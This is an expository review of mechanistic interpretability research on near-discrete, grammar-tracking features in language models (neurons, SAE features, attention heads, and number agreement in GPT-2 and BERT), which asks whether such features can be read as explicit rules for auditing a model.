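# Near-discrete features in language models and whether they can be read as rules

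## Near-discrete features and what reading them as rules requires

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training sets the billions of numbers that govern this computation, and no programmer writes the rule by which the model picks a verb form or declines a request. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of such networks to work out how they produce their output. They have found parts that behave almost like switches, most often for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. Where a model's behaviour depends on such parts, an auditor might write it down as explicit rules ("if this feature is on, the model does that") instead of guessing at it from a sample of answers. Whether this is possible in practice depends on what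 counts as a feature and what it takes for one to be "on".

### Inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer adds to a token's vector twice (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, 2026). First, the attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. Then the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately and adds its own result. The MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation.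 More broadly, an activation is the number, or list of numbers, that any part of the network produces for a given token.

Because the layers only add, the vector at any depth is the sum of what all the earlier parts contributed, and researchers can trace or delete contributions one at a time. Kervadec and colleagues count 5,022,103 separate operations for a text of only 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

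A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally, such as a noun being plural. Sometimes a feature has its own neuron, but quite often it does not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated properties, so its activation does not show which of them is present.

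The usual explanation is superposition. A model can represent many more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, that is, its own combination of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours that share two dimensions, where a purple such as (1, 1) is both red and blue. Directions that share dimensions interfere, since a strong activation along one also shows up faintly along its neighbours. The interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at a time and the directions are nearly at right angles. High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many such directions, and in *Representational Capacity* (2026) the number of concepts that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that superposition in large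 language models is still a hypothesis. If it holds, anyone looking for a grammatical switch has to look for directions as well as neurons.

The standard tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

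Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{b}$ a fixed offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the dictionary vector of feature $i$ (its direction, with length one), $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the strength with which feature $i$ is active, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ the error, whatever the dictionary fails to capture. The strengths come from an encoder:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

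The matrix $W_e$ and the offset $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned, and ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training penalises the squared size of the error and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty drives most strengths to zero, so only a few features account for any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found SAE features easier to interpret than directions from other methods. However, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) refers to growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than plain linear methods. The formula also limits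 what rules about features can cover, because they must leave out whatever is in $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$.

### Finding a property and changing it

To learn whether a model represents a property, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts, say, whether the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models. Of the 147 probing studies they coded for outcome, 85% recovered the target syntactic information. This success rate hardly varied across grammatical phenomena, although the models' actual performance varied a good deal, which counts against treating a successful probe as a sign that the model uses the information.

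Causal interventions give stronger evidence. The experimenter removes an activation, replaces it with one from a different input, or adds to it, then lets the rest of the network run and observes the output. For example, one feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary responds to Arabic script. When they set it to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they held it at its highest observed value after a prompt of the numbers one to ten, the continuations changed in a way consistent with that interpretation. However, setting an activation to zero can push the network into states it never reaches in ordinary use, as Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge about their own method, so part of the observed effect may be general damage to the network's processing. Interventions are also still rare in work on grammar, where Graichen and colleagues put the share of studies that use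 them at 19%.

### Boleda's argument

*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, a position paper by Gemma Boleda (2025), most clearly states the idea that language models contain something close to symbols. It addresses a dispute from the middle of the twentieth century between researchers who describe language with discrete symbols, such as parts of speech and parse trees, and those who use graded quantities, such as vectors. Boleda argues that neural networks can act in a discrete or a graded way because of their non-linear functions, even though they seem to be wholly graded.

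Her example is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Near zero the curve is steep. Moving the input from −0.5 to 0.5 moves the output from 0.38 to 0.62, so the output preserves differences of degree. Far from zero the curve is almost flat. Moving the input from 6 to 7 only moves the output from 0.998 to 0.999, and any input below −6 gives an output near 0. Training can therefore make the same unit act like a switch, by pushing its inputs to the flat ends, or like a dial, by keeping them in the middle.

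Boleda then reviews evidence of what networks actually do. Studies have found neurons, attention heads and circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a task together) that handle morphosyntactic features, the grammatical properties that shape word forms. For instance, one neuron in an older translation model controls the tense of the French output. She concludes that models trained on language use discrete and continuous modes and much in between, with grammar closer to the discrete end and word meaning closer to the continuous end.

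Boleda calls part of a network near-discrete if it is small, has a causal role in encoding or processing one piece of linguistic information, and has a role that a person can interpret. Other parts may also be involved. She concedes in her limitations section that this definition is itself fuzzy, and offers it as a first attempt with many examples. It sets no threshold for "small" or "interpretable". She also grants that most units respond to several properties and that most properties spread over several units, which is the textbook description of a distributed representation. She answers that networks could process everything in that way but do not. This is a sound argument that near-discrete parts exist, but it leaves open how much of a model's processing they carry out.

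### A near-discrete part need not be two-valued

The definition requires a part to be small, interpretable and causal, which it can be even if its activation varies continuously. A part can also have a two-valued activation without meeting the definition. The table shows the activations of two invented units, in a model that is about to produce a verb, on four sentences with plural subjects and four with singular ones.

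| Invented unit | Plural subjects | Singular subjects | Effect of removing it | Near-discrete in Boleda's sense | Two-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 1.9, 3.1, 4.6 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | Plural verbs turn singular | Yes | No |
| B | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 | None | No | Yes |

Downstream computation depends on unit A, but its values run from 0.0 to 4.6 without a gap between singular and plural. Binarising it means replacing each value with 1 above some threshold and 0 below. A threshold of 0.75 classifies these eight sentences correctly but might well misclassify a ninth. Unit B is a perfect switch, but nothing downstream depends on it. A probe would detect both units, and B would be easier to read.

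Even a causal switch can be hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each requiring a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, which has the lower loss. Its output is binary, but a reader who knows it fired cannot tell whether A or B is present.

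Real SAE features tend to be discrete only when they are off. ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so an inactive feature is exactly 0, while an active one can take any positive value, and the size of that value matters. For the Arabic-script feature described by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic text makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 25% among its weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5. A threshold of 5 would give a clean readout but discard every weaker activation, including some on Arabic text.

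### What a rule readout has to satisfy

The rule "if the plural-subject feature is on, the model produces a plural verb" assumes that the feature has two values, on and off. A graded feature can be used in such a rule only if some threshold can convert it to 0 or 1 without losing information that the rest of the network uses. A researcher can check this by putting the binarised feature back into the network and comparing the outputs with the original ones.

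The rule also requires the feature to have a causal effect. Without one, the feature might merely accompany plural verbs, like unit B, and the rule would fail when the two no longer occurred together, for example on unusual text or after further training. An auditor relying on such a feature could predict the behaviour well on the sentences tested so far but would not know what drives it.

Reading a feature as a rule also requires a short condition, on tokens or on other features, that predicts when the feature is active. The label alone can be misleading, since a feature labeled "plural subject" may respond to any noun ending in -s. The condition has to be short because a list of ten thousand contexts would also predict the activation in those contexts, but would explain nothing about a sentence that isn't on the list.

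Researchers score such a condition by its precision and its recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct positive calls}}{\text{all positive calls}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct positive calls}}{\text{all true cases}}$$

Suppose the feature is on at 100 of 1,000 verbs. The condition "the subject noun ends in -s" picks out 90 verbs, and the feature is on at 81 of them. Precision is 81/90, or 90%, and recall is 81/100, or 81%. Either number alone is easy to inflate, because a condition can reach full precision by picking out just one verb where the feature is on, or full recall by picking out every verb.

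The last requirement is coverage, the share of the behaviour that the rule accounts for. A rule can be two-valued, causal and precise and still describe only a small part of how the model handles plural verbs, because networks are redundant and other parts may do the same job. The Arabic-script feature is a small example. It does not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and Bricken and colleagues found that another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places. Switching off the main feature would therefore not remove everything in the model that responds to Arabic.

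Three of these demands resemble the conditions that Bricken and colleagues set for a useful dictionary: people can interpret when a feature is active, people can interpret its effects, and the features together explain a significant portion of what the layer does. Their list doesn't require features to be two-valued, which is reasonable because graded features can still be useful for understanding a network. That requirement comes from reading features as rules, because a rule's "if" condition either holds or doesn't.

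Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks before the transformer existed. In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik turned small trained networks into rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". In 1996 Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles studied recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and keep a running internal state. They divided the space of those states into cells and treated each cell as one state of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table of moves between them. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used a classical algorithm that learns an automaton through queries, which they answered using the network. These researchers often knew the formal language on which they had trained the network, so they could check the extracted rules against the correct ones. They also measured fidelity, an earlier term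 for coverage, which is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. For language models, the correct rules are known only in a few areas where people had already written them down.

### Why grammar, and where it leaks

Grammar is the best such area. English number has two values, German has three genders, and linguists have described which words must agree with which. In "A student is crossing the street", the verb has to be "is", and there is no form in between "is" and "are", whereas no rule determines when to write "fast" and when "swift". Researchers can therefore build minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and compare the probabilities a model assigns to each. Models also get agreement right most of the time, so they might have learned a rule for it. On BLiMP,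 a benchmark of English minimal pairs, Graichen and colleagues report median accuracies above 85% for every kind of agreement, and below 75% for several phenomena that depend on meaning as well as form, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to.

Boleda argues that grammar is mostly, but not entirely, discrete. Her example is "A group of students from New Zealand is/are crossing the street". The head of the subject is the singular noun "group", so the textbook rule demands "is", but speakers also accept "are" because a group consists of several people. The border between parts of speech is also blurred: "frightened" is a verb in "The movie frightened the kid" but looks more like an adjective in "The kid seemed very frightened". Such cases make any readout harder to score. If a model gives "are" a fair probability after "a group of students", a strict number rule fails to capture this behavior,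 even though the model may be right about English.

Grammatical concepts are convenient to look for, but relying on them also biases the search. In her slides for a January 2026 seminar, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2026) raises the charge of cherry-picking against the kind of evidence she had relied on. Researchers who look for a known grammatical concept inside a model and find it learn little about how common near-discrete processing is, and they can miss switches that match no such concept. Her group had just found a switch of this kind. In many models, though not all, a few dimensions with extreme activations on most inputs push the output towards frequent words such as "the". Her conclusion at that point was "(very tentatively) no evidence for pervasive near-symbolic processing". In the abstract of her March talk, *LLMs as a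 synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language?* (2026), she calls the synthesis a "possibility".

Part of that doubt came from measurements of how much of a network a prediction needs, and newer measurements give much lower figures. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova, Boleda and a colleague (2026) kept only the operations whose output exceeded a fixed size and measured how well these reproduced the full model's probabilities. They found generally dense computation across 13 models; in OLMo2-7B, about 30% of the operations sufficed to recover at least the most likely next token. A few months later, in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, the same four researchers and Iuri Macocco judged each operation by its size relative to the others that feed the same point, and added the largest available one at a time. With this method, about 0.1% of the operations sufficed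 for the most likely token, and 1% for 40 to 60% of the probability. Both methods are reasonable, so a gap this large is a reason not to rely on either figure. Even a subgraph of 0.1% is not yet readable. It still contains some 5,000 of the five million operations in the 100-token example, and Kervadec and colleagues find that the sparsest subgraphs encode shallow statistics such as word frequency.

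If grammar were more discrete than meaning, predictions that depend on grammar should need less of the network than predictions that depend on meaning. In January, Boleda listed this test as still to be done, with the comment "not looking great!".

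## Single neurons and attention heads that track grammar

The tense neuron in Boleda's argument comes from a translation model built as an LSTM, a type of recurrent network older than the transformer. For *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 LSTMs. Fifteen translated United Nations documents from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three reproduced the English. The experiments focus on the 500 neurons in the top layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence.

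The team looked for important neurons without deciding in advance what these might represent. They assumed that separately trained models learn the same useful properties, so a neuron with a close counterpart in another model is probably important. Their simplest score for neuron $i$ of model $m$ is its strongest correlation with any neuron of any other model:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(i, m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho\big(x_i^{m}, x_j^{m'}\big)\right|$$

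Here $x_i^m$ is the neuron's activation from word to word and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Neurons that score higher matter more to translation. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons lowered it by only 2 or 3.

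The two top neurons in this model mostly track a word's position in the sentence. The top 20 also include a detector for plural nouns and a neuron that tracks the gender of an English noun's Spanish translation. This neuron is strongly positive when the translation is feminine ("islands", "measures") and strongly negative when it is masculine ("states", "principles"). English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the encoder must have learned this distinction because the Spanish output requires it.

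In an English–Arabic model, one neuron is positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative on past-tense ones such as "published". It is also negative on "held", so it doesn't depend only on the ending -ed. However, it is weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in -s like "recalls". As a classifier of tense, it reaches an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56. It has an absolute correlation of 0.69 with its closest counterpart in the French models, but 0.33 in the models that reproduce English, which can copy a verb without working out its tense.

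### Changing a translation through one neuron

To test control, Bau and colleagues used a supervised classifier, and not their correlation ranking, to find the encoder neurons that best predict a property of the translated word. They set one or more of these neurons to a chosen value on the source word and let the decoder, the half that writes the translation, continue as usual. An attempt counted as a success if the corresponding word in the new translation had the intended property. The best results for the English–Spanish model were:

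| Change | Neurons modified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Of 1,225 past-tense words, 820 changed to the present and 85 stayed in the past. Most of the rest, 311, no longer corresponded to any tensed word. Of 3,235 present-tense words, 1,586 changed to the past, 256 stayed in the present and 1,363 lost their tense. So the intervention nearly always removes the original tense, but it produces the opposite one only about half to two-thirds of the time.

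Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are harder to change because they are more distributed than tense. Modifying more than five neurons did not help, though, so the missing information is not simply in the next few neurons on the list. Gender is also hard to change because each Spanish noun has a fixed gender, so the model has to pick a different noun. This happened with "las partes interesadas" (the interested parties), where changing one neuron replaced "partes" with the masculine "partidos", which, as Boleda notes, refers only to political parties. Where Spanish has no such near-synonym, the attempt will fail however localised gender is in the network.

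A neuron that detects a grammatical feature well may still be a poor means of controlling it. The plural-noun detector reaches an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the tense neuron, yet number was harder to change than tense. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different models.

In the French example that Boleda quotes, changing one neuron on the word "supported" turned "a appuyé" into "appuie", but the activation had to be set to −20. An LSTM neuron's output ordinarily stays between −1 and 1, because it is the product of a sigmoid and a hyperbolic tangent. The decoder evidently uses this neuron as a sign of tense, but the example doesn't show that the neuron determines the tense at the values it normally takes. The Spanish examples are better evidence because their values fall within the normal range. A value of −0.25 was enough to produce "partidos", and 0.125 turned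 the plural phrase into the singular "la parte interesada". Bau and colleagues call all these sentences cherry-picked, so the success rates are stronger evidence.

### Part-of-speech and verb neurons in transformers

Transformers contain similar neurons. Nadir Durrani, Fahim Dalvi and Hassan Sajjad (2023) found neurons for parts of speech in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three early transformer models. In RoBERTa, neuron 624 in layer 9 responds to verbs in the simple past, and neuron 750 in layer 2 to verbs in the present continuous. They found far fewer neurons for function words, such as determiners and numerals, than for nouns and verbs, and suspected that models represent nouns and verbs in a more distributed way. The count alone cannot settle this, because fifty neurons for verbs might each hold a small part of the information or might be near-copies of one another.

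A model can also contain grammatical neurons without depending on them much. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a 2019 experiment that compared neurons for morphological and semantic concepts with neurons ranked only by their effect on performance. Removing the second group, which mostly tracked position, conjunctions and punctuation, affected the model more.

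Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched more systematically in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using probes that predict a property from at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, this means finding the single neuron that best predicts the property. They tested over 100 properties on seven openly available language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training). Larger models used fewer neurons for many properties, such as the programming language of a text, but model size made little difference for part of speech.

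The neurons they found often match a grammatical category only in part. In the largest model, the best neuron for passive verbs has high recall but low precision. It fires on all passive verbs, and also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun. The best neuron for verbs in general has high precision but lower recall. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives or plural root verbs. A rule based on the textbook category would describe both neurons wrongly. A more accurate rule might exist, but someone would first have to discover the category. Low precision can also mean that the neuron is polysemantic.

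### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether such neurons recur across training runs. If they don't, a rule about them would have to be rediscovered for every new model. The study used five copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their random starting values. Like Bau and colleagues, they looked for each neuron's best-correlated counterpart in the other models, over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation that the neuron reaches with random mixtures of neurons from the same layers, because some match will turn up by chance in a large network.

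Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model (1.27%) exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. The share was higher in the small model, at 4.16%. The team acknowledge that no principled threshold exists, so these percentages depend on the cutoff they chose. Many of the universal neurons they found respond selectively to negation, plurals or verb forms, and these are spread over the whole depth of the network. The most common type responds to one particular word or word piece, which makes it about as discrete as a neuron can be, but it doesn't track grammar.

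*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five newly trained models, finds that over 80% of universal neurons remain universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly worsens the model's predictions. The removal result is causal evidence about universal neurons as a group, but it does not show what the plural neurons among them do.

### From a neuron to the words it promotes

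A neuron that responds to plurals in the input need not affect the output, so Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied the output directly. An MLP layer adds $\sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i$ to a token's vector, where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ a fixed vector that the neuron writes. If $\mathbf{e}_w$ is the vector that the model uses to score the word $w$ at the end, then the neuron's contribution changes the probability of $w$ by a factor:

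$$p(w \mid \mathbf{x} + m_i\mathbf{v}_i) \;\propto\; \exp(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{x}) \cdot \exp(m_i\, \mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

The products $\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$ do not depend on the input, so each neuron has a fixed list of words that it promotes most. Graduate students looked for patterns in the top 30 words of 280 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 and WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia. A pattern could cover as few as four of the 30 words. In WikiLM, the students assigned 55.1% of the top words to a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%.

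Most of the patterns are semantic, such as food and drink, but some are grammatical. Neuron 1900 in layer 8 of GPT-2 promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and "where", and neuron 3025 in layer 6 of WikiLM promotes adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly". Geva and colleagues found these two examples by reading the weights, without changing the neurons, so the word lists show which way each neuron pushes the prediction but not whether it determines the prediction.

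Even the direction of a neuron's effect can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found many neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 that lower the probability of a class of words, for instance years such as "1970". These neurons fire far more often when the next word is a year, probably because they correct an estimate that other neurons have pushed too high. An auditor who knew only the weights might write the rule "if this neuron is on, the model does not produce a year", which would fail when the next word is a year, the case in which the neuron fires most often.

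### Attention heads as grammatical links

Some grammatical facts concern a pair of words, so researchers have looked for them in attention heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested all 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) of BERT, which, unlike GPT-2, sees the words on both sides of a gap. They used each head as a classifier without any training, taking the other word that receives the most attention from a given word as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* text and a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next one.

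| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive to its noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject to its verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

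In "its giant Renton, Wash., plant", head 7-6 connects "its" to "plant" across the words between them, which a rule about neighbouring words would miss. Several other heads in the table do little better than the baseline, and no head does well at syntax as a whole. Some heads track more than one relation. Head 7-6 is also the best for adverbial modifiers, at 48.8%, and head 4-10 is the best for four relations.

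Some of these heads seem to more or less switch off for some words. Head 8-10 connects objects to verbs, but for words other than nouns, it attends mostly to a separator token that marks the end of a text segment. Clark and colleagues estimated from gradients that, from layer 5 on, changing the attention to this token hardly affects BERT's output. They suggest that a head attends to the token when its function does not apply. They did not remove or alter the heads, so the accuracies show what a head tracks but not whether BERT needs the head.

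### Backup heads and the remaining tenth

When researchers remove attention heads, other heads may take over. Boleda describes a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) found in GPT-2 small. When a sentence introduces John and Mary and then has John give away a drink, the circuit predicts that Mary receives it. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others stop later heads from attending to it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary". When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the circuit still partly worked, which they traced to backup heads that did the same job. An auditor who saw no change after removing a head might therefore wrongly conclude that the head had no role.

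Polysemanticity is the other difficulty. Boleda cites a manual study by Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who judged around 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small to be polysemantic. Her general reply is that networks could distribute everything but do not. She applies it to the remaining 10% of heads, which specialise even though sharing would let the network store more features.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the argument rests on about 14 of them and on human judgements, which can err in both directions. The 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues describes a neuron whose strongest activations come mostly from German words beginning with "Schönhe-", but which also fires on many unrelated word sequences. Someone who looked only at the top examples would call it specialised. The same study describes a neuron for the titles of scientific papers that a hasty annotator would call polysemantic,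 because more than half of its activations seem to be on something else, though they are on section titles.

If the tenth is about right, superposition can explain it without a separate symbolic mode. In small artificial models, the most frequent and important features get their own units, free of interference, while rarer ones share. A network that economises on space would then produce specialised heads. Boleda also does not report how many of the specialised heads deal with grammar. Her reply therefore gives an auditor little reason to expect that a particular grammatical property will have its own head.

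### Neuron-level studies since 2025

BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and newer evidence suggests that single neurons do track grammar, but as part of larger groups. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds neurons for noun number and verb number within a 500-node circuit for subject–verb agreement. One of them, in layer 30, is strongly positive on the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, including the singular noun for "person", so the label "singular" would misdescribe it on Russian text. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the units involved in agreement are not specific to one construction. If so, a rule about such a unit would cover more than one sentence type, but the unit's activation alone would not be enough to identify which construction is present.

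### The four requirements

None of the grammar neurons is clearly two-valued. The 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, whereas the inputs to ordinary neurons follow a bell curve. That makes "off" easy to recognise, but "on" still covers a wide range. To label neurons, the study measured how much of the variance of an activation $v$ disappears once one knows a yes-or-no property $y$ of the token:

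$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property. The measure equals 1 only if the neuron has one fixed activation on all tokens with the property, for example all plurals, and another on everything else, so it would be a good test of whether the neuron can be read as a rule. In the translation models, the effect on the output is also graded. As Bau and colleagues changed the Spanish tense neuron, "apoyó" (supported) first became the imperfect "apoyaba" and then the present "apoya".

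The tense neuron has the best causal evidence, because Bau and colleagues changed it on thousands of words and counted the results. The evidence for the wh-word neuron comes from weights, and the evidence for BERT's possessive head comes from its match with annotations.

Short conditions can describe some units. "Is a plural noun" predicts the activity of one neuron in a translation model with an F1 of 0.87, and "attends from a determiner to its noun" describes one BERT head with 94.3% accuracy. For the verb neurons in Pythia, the obvious conditions either miss many activations or apply to too many words.

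A rule about a single neuron covers little of a model's behavior, and may cover even less in larger models. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons that respond to French text. This raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The effect shrank about 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 44-fold. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and being in French is a property of a whole text, not of a word form. But if grammar neurons behave the same way, a rule about any one of them will account for very little of a large model's behavior.

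## Subject–verb agreement and the encoding of grammatical number

A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has matched the verb to "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) calls a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, because it competes with the subject. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) uses a test in which a model must prefer the right verb in both "The farmer near the clerks knows" and "The farmers near the clerk know". Otherwise, a model that always chose the plural would pass half the time.

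GPT-2 and most current models process text from left to right and compute the next word from the vector of the last token. In "the keys to the cabinet", that token is "cabinet", so the information that "keys" is plural has to reach the vector of a singular noun. The rule "a plural subject takes a plural verb" summarizes that whole route.

### Swapping the subject in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured how far GPT-2's preference moves when only the number of the subject changes. For a prompt $u$, let $y(u)$ be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. Replacing "author" with "authors" makes the wrong form right, and the relative change in the ratio is the total effect:

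$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{1}{y(u_{\text{singular}})\; y(u_{\text{plural}})} - 1$$

When the verb directly followed the subject, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. If both versions of a sentence contribute equally, these values correspond to odds of roughly 30 to 1 and 70 to 1 in favor of the correct form. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised the effect, while phrases containing an attractor lowered it. Models with random weights had effects near zero.

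Finlayson and colleagues then kept the sentence unchanged and set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had with the other subject. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects of the most influential 5% of neurons grew towards the top layers. When even one word came between them, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. GPT-2 therefore seems to have two mechanisms for one grammatical rule. In larger versions of GPT-2, the most influential neurons had smaller effects, and the peaks spanned more layers.

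### How number moves through BERT

Later studies changed directions instead of neurons. They used BERT, in which a blank can stand for the verb, so that the verb has a position of its own. Two of these studies find the number directions in the same way. They train a linear probe to separate singular from plural, remove the direction that the probe uses, train another probe on what is left, and repeat. If $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_k$ are the resulting directions and $\lambda_j$ is the coordinate of a token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{b}_j$, the intervention is:

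$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j \mathbf{b}_j$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ erases number from the vector, and setting $\alpha = 2$ reflects the vector, as if the subject had the opposite number.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, erased number from sentences taken from Wikipedia. They did this either at the subject noun or at the blank, in one layer at a time, and recorded how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost:

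| Layer | Erased at the subject noun | Erased at the blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

For agreement, BERT depends on the subject noun's vector up to layer 6 and on the vector at the blank where the verb goes from layer 10 on. Removing the same number of random directions barely reduced accuracy, except in layer 0, where it fell by 3 to 6 points. Most of the number information reaches the blank indirectly, through other tokens. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the blank from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, but when they stopped every token from attending to it, accuracy fell by up to 40.

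The encoding also changes form between the noun and the verb. Erasing at the noun the directions found on verbs did not hurt performance, nor did erasing at the blank those found on nouns. A "plural" probe trained on nouns would therefore give a meaningless reading at the verb, even though BERT represents number in both places.

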